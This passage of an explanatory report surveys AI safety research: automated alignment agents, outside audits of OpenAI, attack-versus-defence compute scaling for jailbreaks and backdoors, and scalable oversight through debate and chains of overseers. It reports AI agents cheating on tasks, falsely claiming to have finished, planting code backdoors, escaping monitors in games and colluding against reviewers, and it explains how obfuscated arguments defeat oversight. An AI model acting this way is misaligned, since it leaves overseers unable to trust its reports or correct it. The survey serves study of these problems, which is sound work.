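For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing the results. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so some of it is luck. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. But an agent costs about $4 an hour, against the $150 they paid each researcher,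 so a company could afford to run many more agents.

Chen and colleagues confirmed that the agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), mostly by rerunning the same method to get a higher score by chance. None of the methods the researchers reported came from these attempts.

The main limitation is that all ten failures already had benchmarks. Before the agents started, someone had named each problem, written examples of it and built a way to score it. Chen and colleagues point out that the agents have nothing to optimise when a failure is too new or too rare to have a benchmark. Automated researchers can therefore greatly speed up repairs without discovering new kinds of failure, though they may give people more time to look for them.

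In another experiment, agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 used Petri scores instead of public benchmarks. In about 60 hours, they raised the alignment score of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to 65%, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. Using audit scores makes it possible to repair behaviour that an audit can detect but no standard test covers. But the experiment targeted the same ten failures, and Petri is no longer an independent check on a model once agents have optimised that model's Petri score.

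### Can outside assessors find what developers miss?

Outside assessors may not share the developers' blind spots, because they can bring different methods and ideas about what counts as a failure. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, announced agreements with four organisations that would work inside the company.

A team of six from Apollo Research will spend four months examining whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers, and whether the company's safeguards would detect it. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that existing tests and monitors may have missed. Transluce will spend six weeks assessing the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

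METR's assignment comes closest to a search for unspecified misbehaviour, because METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run. Transluce's could be just as valuable, because OpenAI would find it hard to notice gaps in the tests on its own. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the assessors receive some of the same resources as OpenAI's researchers, including source code, training data and versions of models saved during training.

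Critics say this is much less than OpenAI promised. In September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. thezvi welcomes the agreements but notes that the projects are short, the assessors cannot read the company's Slack messages, and OpenAI limits which staff they can talk to. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. METR had also wanted to study internal incidents, and OpenAI acknowledges that the agreed scope is narrower than METR proposed.

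Apollo also faces limits on what it can publish. It can't publish information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers when OpenAI has declined to confirm something, and how that or any redaction affects its conclusions.

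The disagreement became public in early December. According to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had interpreted the entire scope of the assessment as part of one model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, said Meinke had misrepresented the initial access. He said the assessors had the company's largest training run, the transcripts, the monitors and contact with staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. Neither side has publicly named a request that OpenAI refused, so outsiders cannot easily judge who is right.

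The dispute matters because Apollo is checking, among other claims, the claim that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, and one part of one training run could not support such a broad conclusion. Nightingale, an AI safety non-profit, expects Apollo to have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

Even with full access, outside assessors need a lot of computing power to read what they receive. Hall and Thompson (2026) report in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* that the METR team investigating the Hugging Face attack spent roughly $400,000 in API credits on AI analysis. The team repeatedly had to ask OpenAI for more capacity, and its limit rose from 40 million to 400 million tokens (pieces of text) a minute. An assessor with a smaller budget, or one dealing with a less cooperative company, would have had to leave much more of the evidence unread.

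## Does extra computing power help attack or defence more?

At any given model size, extra computing power has helped attackers more than defenders, at least in the small language models where researchers have measured both. This might reverse in larger models, because the same defensive effort seems to protect them more. But some of the most hopeful evidence concerns outside attackers and does not apply to a system searching on its own.

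### How to read the slope

Suppose researchers plot how much compute an attacker needs to reach a fixed success rate, say 2%, against how much compute the developers spent on defence. Both axes are logarithmic, so equal distances stand for equal multiples. If the points fall on a straight line with slope s, then

A = c · Dˢ

where A is the attack compute needed, D is the defence compute, and c sets the height of the line. Doubling D multiplies A by 2ˢ. With a slope of 1, attack costs double too, so both sides can keep doubling their spending and the success rate stays at 2%. With a slope of 0.5, attack costs rise only 1.4 times, and an attacker who also doubles its spending gets past the 2% mark. After ten doublings each side is spending 1,024 times as much as before, but the attacker needed only 32 times as much to keep up.

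The slope doesn't measure how much computing power an attack needs to begin with. If that starting amount is high enough, a developer with a slope of 0.5 could be safe from any realistic attacker for years.

The height of the line can also change when developers move to a larger model. In this invented example, both models have a slope of 0.5, but the larger model's line is four times as high.

| Defence compute | Attack compute needed, smaller model | Attack compute needed, larger model |
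|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 |
| 16 | 4 | 16 |
| 64 | 8 | 32 |

A developer who moves from the smaller model with 1 unit of defence to the larger model with 4 units raises the computing power needed for an attack from 1 to 8. That is an eightfold increase for a fourfold increase in defence, even though neither model has a slope above 0.5. A slope below 1 therefore doesn't determine whether attackers or defenders gain the advantage if models keep growing.

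In the toy model of two searches, the slope is exactly 1 if flaws range evenly from obvious to almost undetectable, because the risk then depends only on the ratio of the two efforts. If all flaws are equally hard to find, the slope roughly equals the average number of times the developers' search has hit each flaw, which is about 0.1 for the million obscure flaws and 10 for the hundred findable ones. A slope below 1 in this case means that the developers have found less than 63% of the flaws.

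### What happens on small models?

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, measured attack and defence on two families of open models, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, or adjustable weights) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 14 billion). Most of the experiments turned the models into classifiers for six simple tasks: spotting spam, telling whether a film review is positive, picking the more helpful of two conversations, picking the more harmless of two conversations, checking a password, and saying which of two words is longer. A seventh task tested whether Qwen chat models refuse harmful requests. Attacks on classifiers are easy to score because an attack succeeds if the model answers correctly before it and wrongly after it.

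All three attacks add a short string of text to the input. One tries random strings, one uses the model's gradients to improve the string, and one builds the string piece by piece.

Without defensive training, larger models were not reliably harder to attack. On film reviews, the gradient attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, though, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one about 50 times smaller.

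Adversarial training helped at every model size. Each round added 200 new attacks on the current version of the model to the training examples. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds took it below 5%. Larger models needed fewer rounds, but each round took so much more compute that they used more overall.

The researchers then plotted the attack compute needed for a 2% success rate against the compute used for adversarial training. The slope was below 1 at every model size they studied. They don't give numerical values for the slopes, so the 0.5 above is only an illustration.

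As the models grew, however, the whole line moved in the defenders' favour. If this continued, a large enough model would eventually take more computing power to attack than to defend. I put limited weight on this extrapolation because it starts from models far smaller than those that companies now deploy. Some of the shift also comes from the computing power needed to run larger models. Every attack has to run the target model many times, so attacks would need more computing power as models grew even if larger models were no harder to fool.

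The two axes also measure compute differently. Defence compute is a one-time total that covers every future input, while attack compute is the amount used to attack one input. At a 2% success rate, an attacker would have to use that amount about 50 times, on average, to get one success. The plot therefore shows how the two amounts change relative to each other, but not which side uses more in total.

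### What if the attack is unfamiliar?

The slopes get worse for defenders when the attack differs from the one used in training. This matters here because developers can't train on a failure they haven't foreseen.

Training against the gradient attack also protected models from the weaker piece-by-piece attack. Training against random strings gave much less protection from the gradient attack, whose success rate fell from above 95% to below 75% on small models and fell less on large ones.

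Howe and colleagues also moved the hostile string. When they placed it 90% of the way through the input instead of at the end, large models kept most of their resistance, while small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When they placed it at the beginning, no model reliably kept its resistance. That result is striking for such a simple change, though they ran the test only once per model because it was expensive.

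Better defences might improve the slopes. The gradient attack is an inefficient way to generate training examples, and companies also use filters and other safeguards that these experiments did not include.

### How does the cost of defence grow with model size?

In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) reanalysed the public data from these experiments to study how much defence a model needs as it gets larger. The paper is a single-author preprint, but Canale registered the method and decision rule before looking at the results, which makes it harder to pick a favourable analysis afterwards.

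The main analysis covers eight Pythia spam classifiers, the largest with 2.6 billion parameters. Canale counted the compute needed to bring the success rate of a fixed-strength attack down to 10%, including the search for attacks to train on. That compute grew as N^0.60 (95% interval for the exponent: 0.42 to 0.78), where N is the number of parameters, so a model ten times larger needed about four times as much defence compute. Pretraining, the original training of these models, takes ten times as much compute for the same increase in size. The compute needed for defence therefore fell from about 0.3% of pretraining compute for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest.

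The training recipe also changed with model size, from 60 rounds of adversarial training for the smallest model to 5 for the largest. Canale thinks this plausibly inflated the compute measured for small models and so made the exponent look too low. Among the four smallest models, which shared a recipe, the exponent was 0.25, but the interval ran from −0.37 to 0.87. When training used only random strings, no model reached the 10% target against the gradient attack, so the compute needed to reach it couldn't be measured.

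Canale also ran new experiments on Qwen2.5 models, most with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and corrected four kinds of failure with a small amount of extra training.

| Failure | Growth of the compute needed to correct it | Canale's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| False answers | N^−0.05 | Slower than model size |
| Risky stated preferences, such as seeking power | N^0.48 | Slower than model size |
| Sycophancy | N^0.89, or N^0.83 with extra runs | Undetermined |
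| Planted backdoor, trigger known | N^1.01, with a very wide interval | Undetermined |
| Planted backdoor, trigger unknown | No estimate | Undetermined |

Canale modelled the backdoor on the one in *Sleeper Agents*, where a trigger in the prompt sets off a hostile sentence. When the defender knew the trigger, 128 to 256 training examples removed the behaviour at all five sizes tested. When the defender didn't know it, 4,096 examples removed it at only one size. Knowing the trigger therefore helped more than training on 16 times as many examples did. The set-up may exaggerate the difference, because Canale stored the backdoor in a frozen add-on that the safety training could counteract but not edit.

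The Qwen experiments measure the effort needed to correct a failure, but not the effort needed to find it. That is their biggest gap when comparing developers' search with the AI system's, because finding a failure may be harder than correcting it.

Canale also gives a mathematical reason to distrust trends from small models. Suppose that correcting one kind of failure initially takes 90 units of effort and grows as N^0.5, where N is model size relative to the starting size, while correcting another takes 10 units and grows as N^1.2. Over the first tenfold increase in size, the total effort grows with an exponent of about 0.65. Over the third tenfold increase, the exponent is about 1.1, because the second kind now makes up most of the total. In Canale's data, the exponents for false answers and risky preferences rose towards the larger sizes, and for the largest models the data don't rule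 out effort that grows as fast as model size.

### Why don't the two papers contradict each other?

Howe and colleagues hold the model's size fixed, measure how the compute needed for an attack changes as defence increases, and find that attack has the advantage. Canale studies a different question, which is how the compute needed for defence changes with the model's size when the strength of the attack is fixed. He finds that defence needs relatively less compute as the model grows.

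Both results can hold at once. Suppose the attack compute needed is

A = c · N^0.7 · D^0.5

At any fixed model size, the slope is 0.5, so the attacker has the advantage when both sides double their compute. Canale's attacker always makes the same number of steps, and each step takes more compute on a larger model, so its total compute grows in proportion to N. If A is proportional to N, D grows as N^0.6, which matches Canale's estimate. I chose the exponents to produce this match, and the papers use different target success rates, so this shows only that the findings are compatible.

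Under the same formula, the hopeful trend requires the model to keep growing. If a developer always spends the same share of pretraining compute on defence, D grows in proportion to N, and the compute needed for an attack grows as N^1.2, which is faster than the defence compute grows. If the model stays the same size, a developer who adds defence compute still falls behind an attacker whose compute grows at the same rate.

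### How much does the price of an attack vary?

Attacks differ widely in ways that a single slope does not show. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) compared ten open models by how much compute an attack needed to succeed on half of a set of harmful requests. They used three kinds of jailbreak: a gradient attack, an attack in which another AI model repeatedly rewrites the request, and a set of ready-made templates.

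The gradient attack needed 20 times as much computing power against a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters as against one with 0.5 billion, while the templates needed only 2.8 times as much. Much of the 20-fold increase reflects the larger model's size, since it has about 15 times as many parameters and takes correspondingly more computing power to run. The templates still worked on 94% of requests to the larger model within ten tries. An attacker who can choose will use the templates because they need less computing power, so the larger model's extra protection against the gradient attack may never matter.

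An attacker can also search for attacks on a smaller model than the target. When Ehghaghi and colleagues developed attack strings on the 0.5-billion-parameter model and used them on a different model with 8 billion parameters, 15% worked. More searching on the small model didn't raise this rate much, so the method is limited, but the computing power needed to find these attacks doesn't depend on the target's size.

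More training did not always make models harder to attack. Tulu 3 was hardest to attack after the stage that trained it on example answers. Later training on people's preferences and on tasks with checkable answers roughly halved the compute that the templates needed, from 52 to 26 trillion arithmetic operations. A version of Qwen3 with special safety training was somewhat harder to break with templates and rewritten requests, but easier to break with the gradient attack, whose success rate rose from 36% to 67%. The safety training had used attacks written in natural language, which do not resemble the gradient attack's strings.

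The compute needed for an attack also depended on the type of harm. Getting the safety-trained Qwen3 model to help with harassment and bullying took about five times as much compute as getting it to help with cybercrime. Ehghaghi and colleagues suspect that safety training data covers some harms much more thoroughly than others. If they are right, a developer could double the compute it uses for defence and hardly affect the type of failure that worries it most.

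These results come from small open models and from attacks that did not adapt to each model's defences, so the computing power needed for an attack is probably lower than measured.

### What happens when attackers adapt?

Defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections are probably much less effective against attacks tailored to them than their original evaluations suggest. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 recent defences. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero. When the team adapted its attacks to each defence, the success rate rose above 90% for most of the defences.

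The success rate of attacks against one defence, which trained a model on known attacks, rose from 2% to 96%. A filter designed to catch hostile inputs did better, but 71% of attacks still got past it. On a selected subset of the tests, automated attacks succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants in a human red-teaming contest collectively succeeded every time.

These figures can't be used to estimate a slope, because Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers plenty of compute to test whether the defences worked at all. The figures do show that testing a defence with a weak attack can put it at completely the wrong height on the plot. They don't discredit every form of adversarial training. Nasr and colleagues say the only kind known to give meaningful protection is training that searches for new attacks on the model as it learns, and that it protects only against the kinds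 of attack it searches for. Howe and colleagues used this kind of training, and OpenAI uses it with GPT-Red.

The two papers also disagree about what a good defence has to achieve. Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that making attacks expensive can be as effective as making them rare, because real attackers have limited budgets and will give up if an attack costs more than it gains them. Nasr and colleagues reply, in effect, that a defence isn't secure if a cluster of chips can break it in a day. I think the first view is right about most criminals, who can look for an easier target, but it is much less reassuring about a government or anyone who can share a successful attack with thousands of others.

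### Do frontier models show the same pattern?

The best evidence on the most capable models measures human effort rather than compute. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart and finds that, for certain kinds of malicious request, the later one took experts 40 times as much effort to jailbreak. Davies (2025) gave the times as about 10 minutes and 7 hours in a December talk, *State of Jailbreaks*. The institute has still found a way past the safeguards of every system it has tested.

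This is a big improvement, but we can't tell whether compute favours defence without knowing how much more the developer spent on safeguards. If it spent 10 times as much to make attacks 40 times harder, the implied slope is about 1.6, compared with 0.8 if it spent 100 times as much. Either figure would also combine the effect of extra defence with the effect of changing the model.

Davies found that models' general capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in their resistance to jailbreaks, and he credits the gains in resistance to engineering investment. This is evidence against the idea that models will become safe simply by growing larger. Davies's finding is compatible with the hopeful trend that Howe and colleagues found in models that had received adversarial training.

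Work from 2026 examines the effect of repeated attempts more closely. If every harmful request had the same 1% chance of getting through on each try, only about 0.004% of requests would still not have got through after 1,000 tries. If some requests are far harder than others, that share falls much more slowly. If it fell in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of tries, for example, about 3% would remain after 1,000 tries.

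*Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026) reports the slow pattern for a commercial GPT model and a much faster one for a small Llama model under prompt injection. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that attack success follows a fixed law, and argues that the apparent speed-up at high numbers of tries can come from testing on a limited set of requests. Its experiments used 400 requests and up to about 10,000 tries on open models, because testing frontier models was too expensive and against their terms of service. This dispute is a good reason not to extrapolate an attack curve from a few hundred tries to a million. Both papers vary only the attacker's effort, so neither shows how much extra defence would offset it.

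### What carries over to a system's own search?

Training protects much less against unfamiliar failures than against familiar ones, and this is the finding that carries over best to unforeseen states. It appeared when Howe and colleagues moved a string to the front of the input, when Ehghaghi and colleagues used an attack that a model's safety training had not covered, and when Canale hid the trigger from the defender. An unforeseen state is, by definition, outside what the developers trained on. I therefore expect the slope for such failures to be lower than the slopes in these papers, although none of them measures it.

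The hopeful shift with model size carries over much less well to a system that does its own searching. In Howe and colleagues' experiments, the attack methods stayed the same while the defended model grew. When the system itself searches, a larger model is also a better searcher, so growth strengthens both sides. The experiments did not test which side gains more in that case.

Cost also doesn't deter a system the way it deters an outsider. A jailbreaker pays for every attempt and may give up. The firm with the complaints pays for its system's compute, and the system bears no extra cost when it comes across the idea of hiding the complaint form. Making the model more expensive to run would lead the firm to use it less, but it wouldn't make the system more likely to choose honest work over the loophole.

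It helps developers that most of a system's ordinary work isn't a search for loopholes. A thousand hours of that work may contain much less relevant search than a thousand hours of a dedicated attack. How much less depends on how often a loophole scores better than the intended solution, as loopholes very often did in the broken tasks that OpenAI's agents faced before they attacked Hugging Face.

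Researchers could measure the slope directly for a system's own search. The firm might train several copies of its system against known loopholes, doubling the training compute each time, then have each copy choose the best of 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 plans for ordinary tasks. The number of plans a copy has to compare before 2% of its choices are loopholes would replace the attack compute in Howe and colleagues' plot. To test for unforeseen states, the firm would also have to leave some kinds of loophole out of the training and count those separately.

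## Can a weaker overseer keep up with a stronger system?

A weaker overseer can keep up with a stronger system only when checking the system's work is much easier than hiding a flaw in it. Whether that holds depends heavily on the task.

Every kind of defensive search needs an overseer that can tell a failure from a success. At the firm with the complaints, someone has to decide whether each plan the system chooses is a loophole. As AI systems improve, the best searcher available may be the system the firm wants to check. The firm could instead use an older model it has good reason to trust, but that model will be weaker, and any model that is just as strong would need checking too. *Scalable oversight* is research on how weaker overseers can reliably supervise stronger systems.

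### What happens when the overseer is weaker?

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had AI models play games in which one side acted as overseer and the other, the evader, tried to get past it. They gave each model an Elo rating for each role. Elo ratings come from chess and turn a difference in skill into a chance of winning. If the overseer's rating is O and the evader's is E, the overseer wins with probability

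1 / (1 + 10^((E − O)/400))

Equal ratings give 50%. An overseer 400 points behind wins about 9% of the time, and one 800 points behind about 1%.

These ratings measure skill at one game. For general ability, Engels and colleagues used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. They then modelled skill at a game, s, as a function of general ability, g:

- s = s₁ when g is below g₁
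- s = s₁ + α(g − g₁) when g is between g₁ and g₂
- s = s₂ when g is above g₂

A model with general ability below g₁ is too weak to play properly, and one above g₂ already plays as well as anyone can. Between g₁ and g₂, each extra point of general ability adds α points of skill, so if α is larger for overseers than for evaders, overseers gain more as models improve. Results from a simple counting game roughly fit this pattern, though some of the weaker models did not fit it.

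The table describes the four main games. The last column gives the overseers' calculated success rate when the evader is 400 points ahead in general ability.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Who gained more from general ability | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers identify the player who is secretly eliminating them | Overseers | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge picks the right answer after two models argue for opposite ones | Overseers | 51.7% |
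| Backdoor Code | A reviewer spots a hidden flaw in a program | Evaders | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor stops an AI from escaping from a fictional company | Overseers | 9.4% |

Debate looks best, but a judge who guessed would be right 50% of the time, so 51.7% is barely better than no oversight.

In Wargames, stronger evaders did barely better than weaker ones, so the overseers' low success rate probably reflects a game that favours evaders more than it reflects the gap in ability. A third model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, narrated each game and decided whether the AI had escaped. Its narration was sometimes repetitive, and in 12% of games it introduced a scientist called Dr Anya Sharma for the AI to manipulate.

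Backdoor Code is the most worrying game for overseers, because evaders gained more from ability than reviewers did. But the stronger models were better only at writing backdoors that worked. Reviewers were no more likely to miss a working backdoor if a stronger model had written it. Even the strongest evaders barely exceeded a 50% success rate against the weakest reviewers, so the 10.0% presumably comes from extending the evaders' steep trend line beyond the models tested.

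All four percentages were calculated from fitted lines, not measured in games between models 400 points apart. The games are also much simpler than real oversight. The backdoors were often obvious to people, and an AI that role-plays an escape may not be able to carry one out. The models date from early 2025 or before, and both overseers and evaders have improved much since then. Engels and colleagues also told the evaders to deceive, whereas a system's own search can produce a harmful plan without any attempt to hide it. An overseer might find such a plan easier to spot.

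### Can a chain of overseers bridge the gap?

Developers could try to work up to overseeing a much stronger system in small steps. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks one that is stronger still. Every check has to work, because a bad model that passes becomes the next overseer.

Engels and colleagues model this by multiplying the overseers' chances of success at each link. Suppose that general ability pays off equally for both sides, with α = 1. Let Δ be the total gap in general ability, n the number of links, and L the lead that an overseer has over an evader of the same general ability. The chain then succeeds with probability

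[1 / (1 + 10^((Δ/n − L)/400))]ⁿ

The table applies this to a gap of 800 points.

| Links in the chain | Overseers have a 400-point lead | Overseers have no lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 25% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 33% | 0.3% |
| 8 | 27% | 0.03% |

Adding links narrows the gap at each one but creates more chances to fail. When the stronger system leads by 400 points, a four-link chain is nearly four times as likely to succeed as a single check, though it still fails two times in three. When there is no lead, every extra link lowers the chance of success. Engels and colleagues likewise find that a single check is best when evaders have the advantage at equal ability. The percentages for their four games already assume the best number of links, so chaining can't improve on them.

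A chain is reliable only if each overseer has a very large lead over the model it checks. For a four-link chain to succeed 95% of the time, each link has to succeed about 98.7% of the time, which requires the overseer's skill at its role to be about 750 points higher than the model's skill at evading it. Developers would also have to repeat the process for later systems. If each chain had a 5% chance of failing and any failure were permanent, they would have about even odds of getting through 13 or 14 chains.

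The calculation treats the links as independent. Engels and colleagues point out that real links may depend on each other, which could make errors build up or partly cancel out.

### Why might checking be easier than doing?

Overseers probably often have an advantage, because checking a solution can be easier than finding one. A sudoku can take an hour to solve but only a minute to check. The same is true of many plans, if someone knows where to look. Suppose the firm's system proposes a website redesign with 400 changes, one of which moves the complaint form out of sight. A manager who reads the whole list could easily miss that change. But if a second model flags it, the manager only has to open the page and look for the form.

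*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) turned this idea into a training method. Two models take turns making short arguments about a question or a proposed action, and a human judges which gave the most true, useful information. The debate is zero-sum, so each model has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

Their theoretical result uses two classes of problem from computer science. NP contains the questions for which a "yes" has a short proof that a judge can check quickly, as with the sudoku. PSPACE contains everything a computer can answer with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes, and is probably a much larger class. A judge working alone can handle only NP questions, but debate lets the judge handle all of PSPACE if both sides play perfectly.

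Suppose a judge wants to know whether White can force a win in a board game that lasts 20 turns, with ten possible moves each turn. There are 10²⁰ ways to play the game, too many for any judge to check. In a debate, one model plays White, another plays Black, and the judge looks only at the final position. If White can force a win and both models play perfectly, White will win, so the judge gets the right answer from a single game.

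Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which two models argued over the identity of a handwritten digit, trying to convince a program that could see only a few of its pixels. With six pixels, debate raised the program's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. Competing models can apparently pick out useful evidence, though recognising a digit is far simpler than judging a plan.

Engels and colleagues calculated that a much weaker judge would do little better than guess, which seems to conflict with the theorem. But their debaters argued freely for three rounds and did not play perfectly, while the theorem shows what debate could achieve under ideal conditions. It gives little idea of how close current models come to achieving this.

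### What if nobody can find the flaw?

Debate has a weakness called the *obfuscated arguments problem*. A dishonest debater can break an easy question into many hard ones, so that an honest opponent knows there must be a mistake somewhere but can't find it.

Suppose the firm's system outputs an argument that its redesign will not stop customers with real problems from getting help. Nobody can test this before launch, so the argument relies on 1,000 steps of reasoning about how customers behave, one of which is false. The opposing model assigns a high probability to the conclusion being wrong, but each step looks plausible. If the judge has time to check only one step and the opposing model has to pick it at random, the chance of finding the mistake is 0.1%.

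Perfect debaters would not have this problem, because they could work through everything. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed debates that an honest side can win with a manageable amount of computation, even against an opponent that uses vastly more. However, debaters have to write out the full argument in a form people could judge, instead of going straight to the disputed step.

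Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues try to keep that shortcut in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One model, the prover, splits its claim into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, gives each a probability. The prover then picks one probability and says whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues on that smaller claim until it reaches something a person can judge. If the prover can't find a wrong probability, the estimator wins.

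This shifts the burden of finding the flaw. In the example, the estimator might give each of the 1,000 steps a 99.9% chance of being true. If the steps are independent, the chance that all are true is only 37%. The prover doesn't know where the flaw is either, so it can't show that any particular estimate is too low, and its argument fails.

A correct argument of the same kind would fail too. If the estimator gave each step 99.99%, the conclusion would have a probability of 90%, but no human judge can tell 99.9% from 99.99%. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require an honest prover to have a *stable* argument, in which small changes to the probabilities of the smaller claims do not greatly affect the conclusion. For example, a prover could support its code with many overlapping tests, so that doubt about any one test would not greatly weaken the case.

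An honest prover can provably win if it has a stable argument and can settle the smaller claims. Even if the argument is unstable, an honest estimator can provably win on average against a dishonest prover while using a comparable amount of computation. So when no stable argument exists, the method rejects some true claims but still guards against false ones.

These guarantees apply only to questions where the correct answer, whether yes or no, has a proof that can be checked efficiently with the help of human judgement. They assume that those human judgements are correct and that training brings both models close to their best strategies. An early version of the paper also had an error in its main theorem, which three of its authors later found and corrected, so human experts can miss a flaw in a proof about oversight even when no one is trying to hide it.

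According to *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), a model that argues honestly and follows the rules can still pursue another aim by revealing information in the transcript that it shouldn't. Debate rewards a model for being right about the question, and its other aims affect the outcome only if the opponent raises them and the judge takes them into account.

### Can developers trust the models that help them?

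The central argument of *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) is that AI helpers can mislead developers without intending to. The team works at the UK's AI Security Institute and includes Geoffrey Irving, who co-invented debate.

Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which AI agents do the research needed to align the next generation of agents, which then do the same for their successors. At each stage, people and agents combine the evidence into an estimate of the probability that the next model is safe to use. This is another chain of overseers, but each link is a body of research instead of a game. To isolate the problem, they assume that none of the agents is secretly working against its developers.

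Some of the research is easy to check, such as whether a program runs. But much of it consists of what Bowkis and colleagues call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. For example, someone has to decide how far the results of an experiment on a model with a planted fault apply to a model that may have developed a fault on its own. Experts may disagree about this or agree on the wrong answer.

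Scientists have recovered from such errors before. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905 led them to abandon the idea. But if researchers wrongly conclude that a powerful AI is safe, they may find out only after deploying it.

Bowkis and colleagues expect mistakes by AI systems doing research to be harder to spot than mistakes by human researchers. One reason is that AI mistakes can be strange. An agent might store a test for deceptive behaviour in a file called scheming_test.py, which would reveal the test to the model being tested. Few human researchers would do that, so few reviewers would check for it. Future AI solutions might also rest on arguments that no human can follow.

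Another reason is that training on human approval is itself a search, and it favours errors that reviewers miss. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 errors that reviewers catch 95% of the time and 50 that they catch 10% of the time. The reviewers catch about 91% of all the errors and miss 95. If training then removes the 1,000 errors that are easy to catch, the reviewers miss 45, but they catch only 10% of the errors the agent still makes.

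The agent's work has improved, because fewer errors get through. But a company that still believed its reviewers caught 91% of errors would be badly overconfident. If training also taught the agent new errors of the second kind, the work could get worse while appearing to improve. Bowkis and colleagues give good reasons to expect reviewers' catch rate to fall, but a lower catch rate does not by itself mean that more errors would get through than in human research.

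Current AI systems' errors are often easy to catch. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed in 29% of samples to have finished. Such errors may go unnoticed when tasks become too hard for anyone to check the answer.

Even correct research can lead to the wrong conclusion if people combine it badly. Suppose researchers start with a 50% chance that a new model is scheming, or secretly pursuing its own objective. They then read ten papers, each of which halves the odds. If the papers are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and the papers show nothing. The chance of scheming is then about 5%, or about 50 times as high.

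AI research makes this problem worse because agents can share weights, training data and ways of reasoning, and can produce far more papers than people can compare. Debate doesn't solve it either, because it was designed to break a claim into a logical argument, not to combine many uncertain and related pieces of evidence. Bowkis and colleagues still think breaking up a task is useful if people judge the parts better than the whole, which is an open question for this kind of research.

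AI agents have made progress on at least one part of the problem. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes an experiment in which a small model trained a stronger one. The researchers scored the training by the share of the gap between the two models that it closed, from 0 if the student did no better than its teacher to 1 if it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two human researchers spent seven days on four promising methods and reached 0.23. Claude agents then reached 0.97 after five more days and 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000.

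Wen, Qiu and colleagues conclude in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that automating this kind of research is already practical. That seems fair for problems whose results can be scored reliably. However, the student had only about 4 billion parameters, and the researchers could measure the agents' progress because they had correct answers to compare with. Bowkis and colleagues worry about research questions for which no such answers exist.

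### Would AI overseers work together against people?

Using several AI overseers helps only if they do not all fail together. If ten reviewers each have an independent 30% chance of noticing a flaw, there is a 97% chance that at least one will. If they are copies of one model and share a blind spot, the chance is still 30%. Extra reviewers also don't help if they all notice the flaw but agree to say nothing.

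Eric Drexler, a researcher known for his work on nanotechnology, argues in his 2025 essay *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* that developers can make such collusion very difficult. They can use many different models, give them competing objectives, limit how they communicate, and ensure that one model's honest report is enough to expose the others. They can also give each model separate, one-off problems, so that it has no history with the others and knows little about its wider situation. Then even a selfish model would have reason to doubt that the others would keep a secret.

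Drexler would divide large tasks in the same way, so no single AI would have to be trustworthy. Some models would compete to propose plans and others to criticise them. People would choose between the plans, specialised agents would carry out the steps, and separate systems would monitor the work.

The main objection is that highly capable models might find a way to cooperate that their designers did not foresee. If every overseer could better achieve its goals by cooperating with the others, they would have reason to search for a way around any rule that made betrayal attractive. This possibility makes the conditions that Drexler lists hard to guarantee, though it doesn't show that collusion is inevitable.

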